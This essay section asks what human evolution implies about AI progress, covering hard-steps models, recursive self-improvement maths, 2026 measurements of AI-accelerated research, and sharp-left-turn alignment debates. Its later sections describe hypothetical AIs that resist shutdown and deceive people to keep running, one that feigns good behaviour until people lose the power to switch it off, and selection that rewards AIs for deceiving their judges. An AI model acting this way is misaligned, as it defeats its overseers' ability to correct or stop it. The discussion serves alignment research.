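People could only have found themselves on a planet where evolution produced intelligent life, so its success here may not be typical of what such a process can do, as the argument so far has assumed. *How Hard is Artificial Intelligence?* (Shulman and Bostrom, 2012) examines how this selection effect affects the case for AI.

The philosopher David Chalmers and the roboticist Hans Moravec argued that because blind evolution produced human intelligence, engineers can probably do so before long. Shulman and Bostrom point out that this assumes intelligence was not extremely hard to evolve. In one possible world they describe, a smooth path leads from the first nervous systems to human brains, and most planets with life end up with human-level intelligence. In another, only one such planet in 10¹⁰⁰⁰ does. Every civilisation that looks back at its history, in either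 world, will see that evolution produced intelligence.

The same problem affects estimates of how much computing it would take to repeat evolution. Cotra's estimate of 10⁴¹ operations covers evolution on one planet. If only one planet in a million produces intelligence, a reliable search would need about 10⁴⁷ operations.

Philosophers disagree about how to reason in this situation. Under the self-indication assumption, people should favour theories on which more observers exist. If intelligence arises on a tenth of suitable planets on one theory and on one in a million on another, the assumption favours the first by a factor of 100,000. This makes it very likely that intelligence evolves easily, almost before anyone has looked at the evidence. Shulman and Bostrom note that some people find this objectionable. Under the rival self-sampling assumption, people should reason as if they were randomly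 chosen from the observers who actually exist. All of those observers live on planets where intelligence evolved, so the fact that it evolved on Earth favours neither theory.

Anyone who takes the second view has to look at the details of life's history, such as intelligence outside the human line. This evidence is useful because the selection effect guarantees only that our own ancestors became intelligent. Octopuses solve problems and use tools, as Mills and colleagues note, yet the last ancestor they shared with mammals was probably a tiny marine worm. Evolution therefore reached a fair degree of intelligence at least twice from very simple beginnings, which would be surprising if that part of the path required extraordinary luck. The later steps could still have been hard. Shulman and Bostrom conclude that the evidence rules out many specific ways intelligence could be extremely hard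 to evolve, but not all of them. They still think evolution's success should make people more confident that human-level AI is feasible.

### Locks that all take the same time

In 1983 the physicist Brandon Carter proposed that the path to humans included a few hard steps, transitions so improbable that on average each would take longer than a planet stays habitable. On most planets not even the first step happens. *If Loud Aliens Explain Human Earliness, Quiet Aliens Are Also Rare* (2021) compares this to cancer. A cell needs several mutations to become cancerous, and each would take much longer than a lifetime to occur in any given cell, but a body has so many cells that one cell may get all the mutations.

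Yudkowsky explains the model with an example in which many lockpickers each try to open five locks in a row within five hours. Some of the locks take ten hours on average and others a hundred, so nearly all the lockpickers fail. The few who succeed spend about as long on the ten-hour locks as on the hundred-hour ones.

An example with two locks shows why. Suppose lock A takes anywhere from 0 to 200 hours to open, lock B takes anywhere from 0 to 20, and all times within each range are equally likely. The chance that A opens during any particular six minutes is 1 in 2,000, and for B it is 1 in 200. The chance that someone spends an hour and a half on A and half an hour on B, each measured to the nearest six minutes, is therefore 1 in 400,000. Half an hour on A and an hour and a half on B is equally likely. The harder lock makes it rarer to open both within two hours, but people who manage it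 spend no more time on the harder lock, on average, than on the easier one.

For a planet that stays habitable for a time *T* and needs *n* hard steps, the average time of step number *m*, counting only planets that complete all the steps, is

*m* × *T* / (*n* + 1)

Watson (2025), in *The hard steps model and whole Earth-system transitions*, uses this formula to estimate how many hard steps led to humans. If humans are the last step, *n* is roughly the time elapsed divided by the time remaining. Carter gave Earth about ten billion habitable years, of which a little under half have passed, so his figures imply about one hard step. Later researchers estimated that complex life has only 1 to 1.9 billion years left, which implies two to five steps. Carter later raised his own estimate in *Five or six step scenario for evolution?* (2007). *Substantial extension of the lifetime of the terrestrial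 biosphere* (2024) notes that a longer future for life would mean fewer hard steps, but that even one could be improbable enough to make intelligence extremely rare.

### Why the last few million years are probably too short

Because successful planets complete their hard steps at fairly even intervals, a very short interval is unlikely to contain one. With *n* = 4 hard steps in *T* = 5.5 billion years, the average interval is 1.1 billion years. The chance that a particular interval is shorter than *x* is 1 − (1 − *x*/*T*)ⁿ, which gives these figures.

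| When the last hard step became possible | Chance of completing it within that time |
|---|---|
| 6 million years ago, around the split from chimpanzees | 0.4% |
| 50 million years ago, with mouse-like ancestors | 4% |
| 500 million years ago, with the early animals | 32% |

Yudkowsky therefore concludes that the step from *Australopithecus* to *Homo sapiens* was about as easy as it looks. If some step was very hard and happened only by luck, it probably came earlier, before anything as intelligent as a mouse had evolved.

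This depends on when the waiting began. A lock may open in a second after someone has worked on it for hours. Watson counts the combination of traits that separates humans from other animals as an unlikely step, because he sees no basic reason why a species with technology could not have appeared at any time in the past 500 million years. On his account, the waiting began long before there were apes, in many kinds of animal, and the last row of the table applies. The fossil record doesn't exclude this, but it gives some support to Yudkowsky. Püschel and colleagues found that brains grew within several human species separately, so the growth itself was probably not one improbable event, though a lucky change in an ancestor of all those species could still have started it.

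Watson also adjusts the formula because some steps took a long time to have their full effect. For example, bacteria that produced oxygen appeared perhaps half a billion years before oxygen built up in the air. If such delays add up to 1.5 billion years, the best estimate falls from four hard steps to between two and three. He suggests that the hard steps were the origins of oxygen-producing photosynthesis, of the complex cells that make up animals and plants, and of humans.

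Mills and colleagues doubt that there were any hard steps. Biologists usually regard a transition as improbable because it happened only once, but there are other reasons it might appear to have happened only once. The first species to make it may have taken all the available space, or others may have made it and died out. For example, an amoeba called *Paulinella* acquired its own photosynthetic structures from bacteria about 100 million years ago, long after the ancestors of plants had done so. Only three species of these photosynthetic amoebae are known. If they had lived and died out a billion years ago, biologists would probably still believe that photosynthetic structures had been acquired from bacteria only once.

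Mills and colleagues argue that humans appeared late because the Earth could not support them earlier. People can't live permanently with less than about half of today's oxygen, and the air has reliably contained that much for only the last 9 percent of the planet's history. Mills and colleagues don't claim to have refuted the hard-steps model, but astronomers may be able to test the two accounts by studying the air of distant planets. Oxygen produced by life should be very rare there if photosynthesis was a hard step, but common on Earth-like planets that are old enough if there were no hard steps.

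### What a hard step would mean for engineers

A step that was hard for evolution may be easy for people. The complex cell took evolution more than a billion years, yet engineers routinely build complicated machines out of complicated parts. Yudkowsky argues that even a problem that took selection 10¹⁰⁰ tries can't be very hard in an absolute sense, because selection is a poor designer.

That is too strong. If a lock has 332 switches, opens at only one setting, and doesn't show when some of the switches are right, blind search needs about 10¹⁰⁰ tries, and an engineer without further clues would do no better. But AI engineers do have clues, because evolution has already produced intelligent animals. Yudkowsky points out that if AI research got stuck below the level of a mouse, researchers could study real mice.

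He expected that if there were a hidden hard step, many different self-improving AI systems would all stall at about the same point, somewhere below a mouse's general intelligence. Language models could pass such a point without anyone noticing, because they learn from the writing of people whose ancestors had already passed it.

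## The self-improvement loop that humans lacked

Natural selection improved brains, but a better brain in one generation did not make selection better at improving the next. Each improvement to a machine that designs machines, however, could speed up later ones. Human history contains only part of this feedback loop, so forecasters have had to estimate its strength from simple models and, in 2026, from measurements inside AI companies.

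### What people could improve and what they couldn't

People have improved nearly everything that a brain works with. Writing stores more than anyone can remember, computers do arithmetic, and universities and journals let thousands of people work on one problem. Some of these gains fed back into further progress. Farming supported more people, more people had more ideas, and some of those ideas improved farming. Human progress therefore sped up even though each new brain had the same basic design and needed about 20 years of care and teaching.

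The missing link ran from knowledge back to the brain.

| Improvement | What people could do | What AI developers can do |
|---|---|---|
| Enlarge the mind | Add more people, or tools outside the brain | Train and run a larger model |
| Speed it up | Pass slow steps to a machine | Use faster chips or more efficient code |
| Copy it | Teach a student for years | Copy the parameters exactly |
| Rewrite it | Learn new methods within the old design | Change the design and train again |

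An AI can't simply read through its own parameters and correct its mistakes, because nobody understands most of what those parameters do. In practice it would have to help design and train a successor, which takes time and chips.

Biotechnology might eventually let humans use their intelligence to give later generations better brains. But even if parents could choose genes for this, each round of improvement would take about 25 years, so a century would allow only four.

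### From outside pressure to a mind that improves itself

In his 2008 essay, Yudkowsky describes natural selection as a roughly constant pressure that shapes animals, which rarely make selection itself work better. Sex was an exception, and it sped up all later evolution. Culture came closer to a self-improvement loop, because one invention makes others easier, but the inventors' brains stayed the same. An AI that could improve its own design would supply the pressure itself, and each success would increase that pressure. Yudkowsky expected such a process either to die out quickly or to run away, because steady growth would require the gains from each round to match the rising difficulty of further improvement almost exactly.

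In his 2013 paper, Yudkowsky describes the possibilities using *k*, a nuclear reactor's multiplication factor, or the average number of new neutrons each neutron produces. For AI, *k* is roughly the number of further improvements that each improvement makes possible.

If *k* is below 1, the process dies out. In many computing problems, each equal gain in performance takes several times as much work as the last. Yudkowsky models this by supposing that work *w* yields an improvement of log(*w*). For *w* = 1,000, the improvement is 6.9 units. Adding that to the work raises the improvement by less than 0.01, and later rounds add practically nothing. In this scenario, engineers could build a machine as clever as John von Neumann, but it would not be worth the cost because the easy discoveries would already have been made.

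If *k* is slightly above 1, AI gradually speeds up an economy to which billions of people and many machines contribute. The world economy has grown roughly exponentially for decades, and on this view machines would raise the growth rate but growth would remain roughly exponential. Yudkowsky attributes something like this position to the economist Robin Hanson. It still allows for enormous change, since Hanson had predicted an economy that doubles in between a month and a year.

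If *k* is far above 1 and the rounds are short, the result is an explosion. Yudkowsky supports this case with the fossil evidence that improvements did not get steeply harder. He also argues that an AI that can reinvest its gains in a better mind, which people never could, should grow much faster than civilisation did. This is a good reason to expect faster growth than in the human past, but it doesn't show that *k* is above 1, because an AI that can improve itself might still find few improvements worth making.

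The argument for a fizzle is incomplete too, because it depends on how much each unit of improvement speeds up further research. Suppose each extra unit of ability takes ten times as much research as the last. If each unit also makes the AI ten times as productive at research, the two effects cancel and each unit takes as long as the one before.

The delay between rounds matters as well. When Enrico Fermi's team started the first nuclear reactor in Chicago in 1942, *k* was 1.0006 and the output doubled every two minutes. The rise was this slow only because about 0.6 percent of the neutrons appear late, when fragments of the split atoms break down. Counting only the neutrons released immediately, *k* was 0.9946, too low to keep the reaction going. If those neutrons alone had given a *k* of 1.0006, the output would have doubled every tenth of a second. An AI that can improve its software within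 hours would resemble this faster reaction, while one that must wait for new chip factories would resemble Fermi's.

### A simple model of feedback

Let *C* be the improvement accumulated so far, and suppose that it grows at the rate

d*C*/d*t* = *C*^*a*, starting from *C* = 1

The exponent *a* measures how strongly past improvement speeds up further improvement, after allowing for rising difficulty. At *a* = 0 there is no feedback, as when improvement is driven by steady outside pressure. The solutions are (1 + *t*/2)² for *a* = 0.5, e^*t* for *a* = 1, and 1/(1 − *t*) for *a* = 2.

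| Time | *a* = 0 | *a* = 0.5 | *a* = 1 | *a* = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 1.3 | 1.3 | 1.3 | 1.4 |
| 0.6 | 1.6 | 1.7 | 1.8 | 2.5 |
| 0.9 | 1.9 | 2.1 | 2.5 | 10 |
| 0.99 | 2.0 | 2.2 | 2.7 | 100 |

With *a* = 2, *C* grows without limit as time approaches 1. The same happens for any *a* above 1, at time 1/(*a* − 1), so *a* = 1.1 takes until time 10. The curves are hard to tell apart early on. At time 0.3, *C* is only about 10 percent higher with the strongest feedback in the table than with no feedback, so a forecaster would need very precise measurements to know which curve AI was on.

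The divergence only means that something outside the model must eventually slow the growth, since nothing real becomes infinite. The model leaves out computing power, which AI systems need to run and to train their successors. It also leaves out experiments, which researchers often need to find out whether an idea works. Finally, it assumes each improvement takes effect at once. If every new model is 20 percent better at research than the last, two rounds a year would raise research ability by 44 percent, while weekly rounds would multiply it by about 13,000 over the same year.

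*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) distinguishes a self-sustaining acceleration from an intelligence explosion. In a self-sustaining acceleration, AI systems can speed up AI progress without any growth in human labour or computing power. The paper uses "intelligence explosion" more narrowly than most writers do, for capabilities that reach infinity in a finite time. Automating all AI research wouldn't guarantee even a self-sustaining acceleration, because the problems could get harder faster than the automated researchers improve.

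In a note for METR (2026), a research group that evaluates AI models, two researchers who co-wrote the paper say the least certain link in the loop is how much a more capable model speeds up the discovery of better algorithms. An acceleration could stall for lack of data or computing power, or because AI improved at research without improving much at anything else. They don't find the evidence for any of these obstacles overwhelming, so they can't rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

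### Hanson's case against a single runaway system

In a 2008 debate with Yudkowsky on the blog Overcoming Bias, Hanson argued that growth comes mostly from many people and firms making small innovations and trading or copying them. Any one project has only a tiny share of the useful ideas, so it gains more from trading ideas with others than from working alone. The first farmers and the first industrial countries gained a lead, but their methods spread. Hanson therefore thought AI could greatly speed up the whole economy without any single system getting far ahead of the rest.

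One of his examples was Douglas Engelbart, whose laboratory invented the computer mouse in the 1960s. Engelbart built tools to help his team build better tools. The team never got far ahead of the rest of the computer industry, which adopted many of its ideas. Yudkowsky replied that this loop was too weak, since a mouse and a better screen left the users' brains unchanged. He also doubted that AIs with different designs could easily share what they had learned, and he thought that growth rates from a time when brains stayed the same are a poor guide to growth once minds improve.

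Hanson's picture fits the AI industry of 2026 fairly well. Rival companies train on much of the same human writing, and OpenAI roughly tied Anthropic's benchmark record within days. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes most progress as incremental, with ideas as important as the Transformer arriving years apart. But companies don't have to share their methods. When METR examined Anthropic's research for *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, because it might help other developers move faster. If AI-assisted research makes such secrets more valuable, a small lead could grow.

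The debate was partly about who would benefit from an acceleration, which is separate from whether one will happen. Several companies that copy one another could still produce an intelligence explosion together.

### Pope's two routes to a fast takeoff

Pope denies that human evolution is evidence for a sudden leap in AI but still thinks a fast takeoff is possible. *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn* describes two ways it could happen, neither of which depends on the analogy to evolution.

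One self-improvement loop that humans lacked is AI systems doing research on AI. Pope expects progress to accelerate sharply around the time they begin to contribute more than people do. Suppose human researchers contribute one unit of work, and the AI contribution starts at a quarter of a unit and doubles every six months. The total is 1.25 units at first, 2 after a year and 5 after two years. Most of the rise comes after AI matches the human contribution, although the AI contribution grows at the same rate throughout.

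Another self-improvement loop is for AI systems to seek out new training data that teaches them useful skills. For example, an AI could improve at bioengineering by collecting and analysing new biological data much faster than human scientists do. How fast this loop runs depends on the subject. A computer can check a mathematical proof in moments, but an experiment on bacteria that need a day to grow takes at least a day, however clever the experimenter is.

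Pope thinks either route would be easier to manage than a leap like the human one, because developers can already study small versions of both. He also expects the gains to be less general, since a model that gathers biological data mainly gets better at biology. The second point is more convincing for the data route than for AI research, which might produce a better learning algorithm that could improve a model at many subjects at once.

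### Whether better software could sustain the loop

New chip factories take years to build, so a very fast takeoff would probably have to come from better software on existing chips. *Will AI R&D Automation cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (Eth and Davidson, 2025), written for the research organisation Forethought, examines whether this could happen once AI systems can do everything that AI researchers do.

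In a simple model, one AI researcher writes one paper a month. Two papers contain enough ideas to double the software's efficiency, so after two months the same chips can run two AI researchers. If the next doubling takes six papers and the one after that takes 18, the doublings take 2, 3 and 4.5 months, and progress slows down. If they take 3 and 4.5 papers instead, the doublings take 2, 1.5 and about 1.1 months. If this second pattern continued indefinitely, the number of AI researchers would reach infinity after eight months. Progress speeds up if each doubling needs less than twice as many papers as the last, and slows down if it needs more.

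Eth and Davidson express this as a number *r*, the number of times software doubles when the total research effort to date doubles. Progress accelerates if *r* is above 1 and slows down if it is below 1. With fixed chips, and ignoring the difficulty of splitting work among many researchers, *r* corresponds to an exponent in the earlier model of

*a* = 2 − 1/*r*

An *r* of 1 therefore gives exponential growth, while an *r* of 3 gives *a* = 1.67, so each doubling takes 63 percent as long as the one before.

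The best evidence comes from the history of software. Epoch AI estimated *r* at 1.4 for image recognition, with a range of 0.8 to 2.4. Its central estimates for four other kinds of program ran from 0.8 for computer chess to 3.5 for programs that solve logic problems. Because these figures mostly measure efficiency and leave out new abilities, Eth and Davidson raised them to a range of about 1 to 4.

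They then lowered the range to between 0.5 and 2 to account for the most serious objection, that past researchers also had more computing power every year. Some of the progress credited to those researchers' ideas may have come from larger experiments. Each new generation of chips may also have made new easy discoveries possible, and that supply would run out if chips stopped improving. In the earlier model, an *r* between 0.5 and 2 means an *a* between 0 and 1.5, which covers everything from steady growth with no acceleration to an explosion.

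Eth and Davidson suggest several ways around a shortage of chips. More efficient software reduces the computing power each experiment needs. AI researchers might design better experiments and stop unpromising ones early. Small experiments can also predict the results of large ones, as when OpenAI forecast some properties of GPT-4 from models trained with less than a thousandth of the computing power. But if an important behaviour appears only in the largest models, small experiments won't reveal it, and those models need more computing power as the field advances.

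Training time is another obstacle. If the first training run takes two months and each later one takes three-quarters as long as the last, any number of runs can fit into eight months. If each takes nine-tenths as long, they can fit into 20 months. But shortening the runs uses up some of the efficiency gains, so *r* must be higher to keep the loop going.

Eth and Davidson estimated a 30 to 60 percent chance that software progress would accelerate by itself if the amount of hardware stayed fixed and society didn't intervene. Software could improve dramatically even if progress slowed down instead. If it first doubles in a month and *r* is 0.7, it improves about thirtyfold within a year. But their estimates of *r* come from data on human researchers, and might not hold for millions of AI researchers that share the same blind spots.

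### How much AI speeds up AI research

Experts at a July 2025 workshop disagreed about how likely AI is to speed up its own development, according to *When AI Builds AI*, a report from CSET, a policy institute at Georgetown University. Much better data has appeared since then, although most of it comes from the AI companies themselves.

Estimates of how much AI raises productivity at Anthropic vary with the measure used. In the second quarter of 2026, the company's typical engineer added eight times as much code per day as in 2024, but Anthropic says this almost certainly overstates the productivity gain. In a March poll of 130 research staff, the median estimate was that AI let them produce about four times as much. Anthropic thinks the true figure was somewhat lower.

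AI does best when someone else has set the goal. In one of the company's standard tests, a model tries to make a small training program run faster. The average speed-up rose from about 3 times in May 2025 to 52 times in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to reach 4 times. In another project, AI agents worked on how a weaker model can supervise a stronger one. They closed 97 percent of the gap between the weak supervisor's performance and the best possible result, compared with 23 percent for two human researchers. But people had chosen the problem and the scoring method, and the result didn't carry over cleanly to full-scale models.

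Choosing what to work on remains mostly a human job, and this limits the total gain. If AI did 90 percent of a project instantly and people did the remaining 10 percent at their old speed, the project would go only ten times faster. Anthropic has some evidence that this limit may loosen. It looked at 129 moments when researchers had taken a wrong turn and asked models what they would have done instead. A separate model judged that the best model of November 2025 beat the human choice 51 percent of the time, and the best model of April 2026 beat it 64 percent of the time. Since the company picked moments when humans had made mistakes, the improvement between models is more informative than the comparison with people.

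OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), published in November, similarly tracks how much the company's researchers use agents, how they spend their time, and how much code and how many experiments they produce. In October, agents completed 46 percent of the research tasks that would take a person two to four hours without help, up from 23 percent in March. They succeeded at 79 percent of tasks that involved monitoring training runs. Udinmwen's *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (2026) reports that they failed at 75 percent of tasks that involved writing the code that runs finished models. The heaviest users spent up to $23,000 a day on agents, so automated research also uses computing power that could have gone to experiments.

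These figures describe tasks, but progress also depends on other things. OpenAI said in an earlier report with the same main title, *Research acceleration* (2026), that bottlenecks would probably keep overall progress from rising as fast as its measures of activity. It also said people still set research priorities and decide which results to pursue.

METR tried to measure overall progress. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR's staff worked at Anthropic for over eleven weeks, held about 15 interviews, and reviewed internal data on benchmarks, computing, staff numbers and AI use. METR's main published measure uses Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Scores on it have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did between March 2024 and then, with a 95 percent interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

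The estimate depends on how METR calculates it. Other reasonable methods gave values from 1.1 to 2.9, and including other companies' models reduced it to 1.4. METR suggests that the earlier scores of Anthropic's models may have been too low, which would exaggerate the later rise, or that Anthropic's models may be less tuned to benchmarks than others. The newest data also matters a lot. Mowshowitz (2026) points out in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that someone who looked only at released models could still argue that progress had jumped once and then returned to its old pace, though the unreleased models make that harder to believe.

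*AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR tentatively attributed about 80 percent of the current acceleration to AI and was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the explanation. METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. Outsiders can't check most of the reasoning because Anthropic removed material, and much of the evidence comes from tasks with clear answers.

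A doubled pace is strong evidence that AI now contributes to its own development, but it isn't yet evidence of an explosion. A one-time gain from automating routine work could also double the pace, which would then stay at that level. If *a* is above 1, the pace must keep rising, but one year of data can't reliably distinguish the two cases.

### How much research labour a doubling requires

Ajeya Cotra, who now works at METR but did not take part in its assessment, thinks the doubling is more important than it sounds. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026), she argues that AI must have made the researchers themselves far more than twice as fast.

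Cotra starts from the fact that progress comes partly from more computing power and partly from better methods. Suppose each used to contribute one unit a year. If computing power keeps growing as before, doubling the total from two units to four requires three units from better methods, so methods must improve three times as fast. To allow for other assumptions, she uses a range of two to three times.

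Finding better methods takes both labour and experiments. In the simple formula she uses, the two are about equally important:

rate of discovery = √(labour × computing for experiments)

If computing for experiments grows as before, labour must become four times as productive to double the pace of discovery, and nine times as productive to triple it. The faster pace also uses up the easy ideas sooner, so after some months productivity has to rise further to maintain it. Cotra roughly estimates that AI now makes Anthropic's researchers about ten times as productive, close to the factor of 12 that some staff reported informally.

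She warns that this could compound, since better models would speed up the researchers further, and a simple extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year. The formula also shows why that might not happen. With a fixed supply of computing for experiments, each further doubling in the rate of discovery requires four times as much labour, or even more if labour and experiments can't replace each other as easily as the formula assumes. A laboratory that can test only 100 ideas a month gains little from a thousand more unless the AI can also identify which 100 are worth testing.

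### Language models as a source of variation

Some systems combine the self-improvement loop with an evolutionary search in which a language model replaces random mutation. Google DeepMind announced one called AlphaEvolve in May 2025. It keeps a collection of computer programs with their scores, shows some of the better ones to a language model, and prompts it to improve them. An automatic test scores each new program, and the good ones join the collection.

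A random change to a program's text usually breaks it. A language model has learned from a huge amount of human code, so its changes are much more likely to work. It can also make two changes together that would be useless separately, which is difficult for natural selection. Searching for better programs this way still requires a fast and reliable test, so it suits mathematics and programming better than questions such as which research project to fund.

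AlphaEvolve found a way to multiply two four-by-four complex matrices in 48 multiplications, one fewer than the best general method known before. It also made part of the software that trains Gemini run 23 percent faster, which cut Gemini's training time by 1 percent. Because AlphaEvolve uses Gemini models to propose its changes, this is a real loop, but it is a weak one, since it would take 69 such reductions in a row to halve the training time.

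The Darwin Gödel Machine, which Jenny Zhang, Shengran Hu and colleagues described in 2025, is a coding agent that rewrites part of itself. It consists of a language model and the software that lets the model edit files and run tests, and it rewrites that software. It keeps an archive of earlier versions, so it can go back to one that seemed unpromising at first. Over 80 rounds, its score on a set of real programming problems rose from 20 to 50 percent. But the language model never changed, so the system was in much the same position as human civilisation, in which people could improve their tools but not their own brains.

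### How selection changes when variation is designed

In biology, mutations are mostly small and have no aim. If AI systems design their own successors, variation will be large and directed, and some familiar results about evolution will no longer hold. The British statistician Ronald Fisher proved one of them in 1930. Without mutation, average fitness never falls, and in each generation it rises by

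variance in fitness / average fitness

Suppose half of a population leaves one offspring each and the other half leaves two. The average is 1.5 and the variance is 0.25, so the average rises by 0.17. In the next generation, two-thirds of the population is of the fitter type, and the average is indeed 1.67.

Even in animals, a less fit type can outcompete a fitter one if most mutations ruin the fitter type but do little harm to the other. In *A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs*, Harris (2026) studies what happens when each generation may look nothing like the last. In his model, every program has certain probabilities of designing various successors, and the lines of descent form an endlessly branching tree. People decide how much computing power to give each program's descendants, and that amount is the program's fitness.

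Fitness need not increase in this model. Each program could design a slightly worse successor, and if no better line exists for people to support, fitness can fall to zero. Harris shows that the program whose descendants do best wins in the long run, even if another program is fitter at first. Suppose one program has a fitness of 2 but all its descendants have a fitness of 1, while another has a fitness of 1 and descendants with a fitness of 1.5. After ten generations, the first line has doubled and the second has grown 38-fold.

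Harris also proves that fitness approaches the highest level the programs can reach if fitness has an upper limit and every AI has at least some fixed chance of starting a line of descendants just like itself. Software can meet the second condition much more easily than animals that reproduce sexually, because sex breaks up even the most successful genome. The theorem describes only the long run, with no estimate of how long that would take. The model also leaves out communication between AIs and any changes in how they design successors in response to what other AIs or people do.

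Fitness in this model measures only how good an AI is at obtaining computing power from people. Harris shows that if people judge the AIs, and an AI can gain resources by deceiving them as well as by doing useful work, selection will favour both ability and deception. He suggests allocating computing power by performance on tasks with objective results, which give an AI less opportunity to gain by misleading its judges.

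## What the analogy is used to show about an AI's goals

Rapid improvement in AI is most dangerous if the AI pursues something its developers don't want. *Are humans misaligned with evolution?* (2023) explains that some writers see a warning of this in human evolution. Natural selection favored humans who reproduced successfully, but people came to want food, sex, friendship and status, and often put these ahead of having children.

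Yudkowsky and Soares use the argument in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, which predicts that superhuman AI built with anything like current methods would kill everyone. One of their examples is sucralose, an artificial sweetener. Human ancestors who liked sweet food got more energy, so the taste for sweetness spread. Their descendants made a substance that satisfies the taste but provides almost no energy, which would have been hard to predict from the ancestors' behaviour. In the same way, a developer might reward a model for being helpful and get a model that pursues a different goal, one that happened to coincide with helpfulness during training.

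People don't change their desires when they learn about this mismatch. Someone who cared only about fitness would give up enjoying what they see if it meant having more descendants, and Soares (2022), in *Humans aren't fitness maximizers*, asks readers whether they would do the same. He grants that no small change to human psychology would raise fitness much, since selection would probably have found such a change already.

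### The sharp left turn

The argument so far doesn't depend on speed. In *A central AI alignment problem* (2022), Soares adds a sudden gain in ability, and the resulting scenario is called the sharp left turn. He expects that some AI will eventually become good at physics, bioengineering and psychology without being trained specifically for its greatest feats, just as humans reached the moon without being selected over generations for rocket engineering. He predicts that its alignment (the match between its goals and what its developers want) will fail at the same time.

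Apes ate because they were hungry and mated because it felt good. They couldn't reason about fitness, so they couldn't have done either for its sake. Humans eventually could reason about it, but they kept the old motives and invented condoms, which let them have sex without reproducing. Their abilities carried over to new situations, but the link between their behaviour and fitness weakened.

Soares thinks ability carries over because an AI can learn the same lessons about accurate thinking from many different situations. According to Byrnes's review of the debate, Yudkowsky adds that the world corrects false beliefs. A model with a false belief makes wrong predictions, and training corrects the errors. But if a model with the wrong goal behaves well throughout training, nothing corrects the goal.

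Soares imagines a company that trains an AI in video games and simulations. The AI follows instructions in English, lets certain characters remove it from a game, and answers moral questions correctly. When it later becomes far more capable, it realises that it can achieve little after being shut down. It then loses its trained habit of accepting shutdown, and may deceive people to stay running. In his view, good behaviour before this point is therefore weak evidence of how the AI will behave later. This makes his prediction hard to test, and he admits that most of the advance evidence he expects has already appeared.

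A commenter on the essay questioned whether the two changes must come together. Matter and energy are equivalent, but making even a little matter takes an enormous amount of energy. Someone reasoning from the equivalence before the industrial revolution could have wrongly predicted that people who mastered energy would soon create matter in large amounts. Similarly, an AI might become a superhuman scientist long before it pursues its own goals consistently enough to resist shutdown. The human case can't rule this out, since it is only one example of how the two developed.

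### Whether selection had a target

Kaj Sotala, who writes about AI and psychology, disputes the premise that selection optimised humans for fitness. Sotala argues in *Genetic fitness is a measure of selection strength* (2023) that selection favours particular traits and that fitness only measures the strength of that selection.

His example is a breeder who likes pale moths. Of 100 moths, 36 have two copies of a light gene variant, 48 have one light and one dark copy, and 16 have two dark copies. The breeder lets all of the first group breed, but only 36 of the second and 8 of the third. If each breeding moth passes on 100 gene copies, a light copy leaves 45 copies on average and a dark one 32.5. The light variant has higher fitness, but the breeder was selecting for colour. In nature, the favoured colour can also change. Soot made dark moths harder to see in English cities, and cleaner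 air later gave the advantage back to light ones.

Sotala therefore asks whether people still want what natural selection shaped them to want. He thinks they mostly do, since they still want to have sex and to have and protect children. In a 2022 study, 78 percent of people either had children or wanted them. Modern contraception also differs less from past practice than it seems to, because foragers had long limited their families through infanticide and neglect. Among the Ayoreo of Bolivia, anthropologists recorded 54 infanticides in 141 births. Farmers, whose children could work, had larger families.

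He concludes that training an AI to care about human values resembles selecting people to care about their children, which worked fairly well. An AI might do even better, because it wouldn't need so many competing desires. His alternative title is *Evolution suggests robust rather than fragile generalization of alignment properties*.

The commenter leogao replied that the colour of wild moths changes because some colours help them survive and reproduce. Reproduction is therefore closer to a target than either colour is. The breeder reverses the causation by choosing a colour first and then deciding which moths reproduce.

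Leogao also pointed out that the argument doesn't require the AI to develop new desires. Suppose an AI always wants to make tiny metal squiggles, but people will switch it off if they are unhappy. It makes them happy for as long as they have that power, and makes squiggles once they don't.

Sotala accepts that a trained behaviour may stop serving its purpose when conditions change, but he rejects the stronger claim that human history gives reason to expect AI behaviour to become unrecognisable. Leogao answered that abstract desires can produce entirely new behaviour. Curiosity, altruism and the fear of death are ancient, for example, but they led people to eradicate smallpox only recently. Sotala thought that people in the distant past would have understood and welcomed this. He is probably right, but they would have welcomed it because they shared the motive, so the example is reassuring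 about an AI only if its basic motives are already good.

### Whether humans have failed by selection's standard

Cannell (2023), in *Evolution Solved Alignment (what sharp left turn?)*, judges evolution's success at alignment by the number of gene copies. By that measure, humans have done more than 10,000 times as well as a typical great ape species. He argues that if intelligence often turned species away from reproduction, there should be ruins left by earlier intelligent species that died out. He also notes that some people do try to have as many descendants as possible. If everyone else stopped having children, any genes that encourage this would spread.

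Commenters objected that selection favours variants that increase their share of the population, even if the population shrinks. Suppose carriers of a variant always leave 10 percent more offspring than other individuals, but the variant also does harm that cuts everyone's offspring by 20 percent once all individuals carry it. The variant still spreads to the whole population because carriers keep their advantage. A previously stable population then shrinks by 12 percent per generation, since 1.1 × 0.8 = 0.88. Population size is therefore a poor measure of what selection favours.

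Cannell replied that humans are a success by any reasonable measure. They have certainly not failed so far, but the absence of ruins from earlier species adds little evidence, because it could also mean that none became intelligent enough to leave any. His point about genes for wanting children is stronger, but that correction takes many generations, and developers might not have that long with a powerful AI.

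Grace (2024) uses a broader standard in *Have we really forsaken natural selection?* She argues that selection in the widest sense favours whatever continues to exist, and that humans might last for a very long time and spread across galaxies. Some commenters said this confuses the survival of a group with the success of individuals within it. Another pointed out that survival and expansion help with almost any goal, so people wanting them isn't evidence that their goals match what selection favours. This is a serious problem for the comparison with AI, because an AI that killed its developers and spread across the galaxy would also pass Grace's test.

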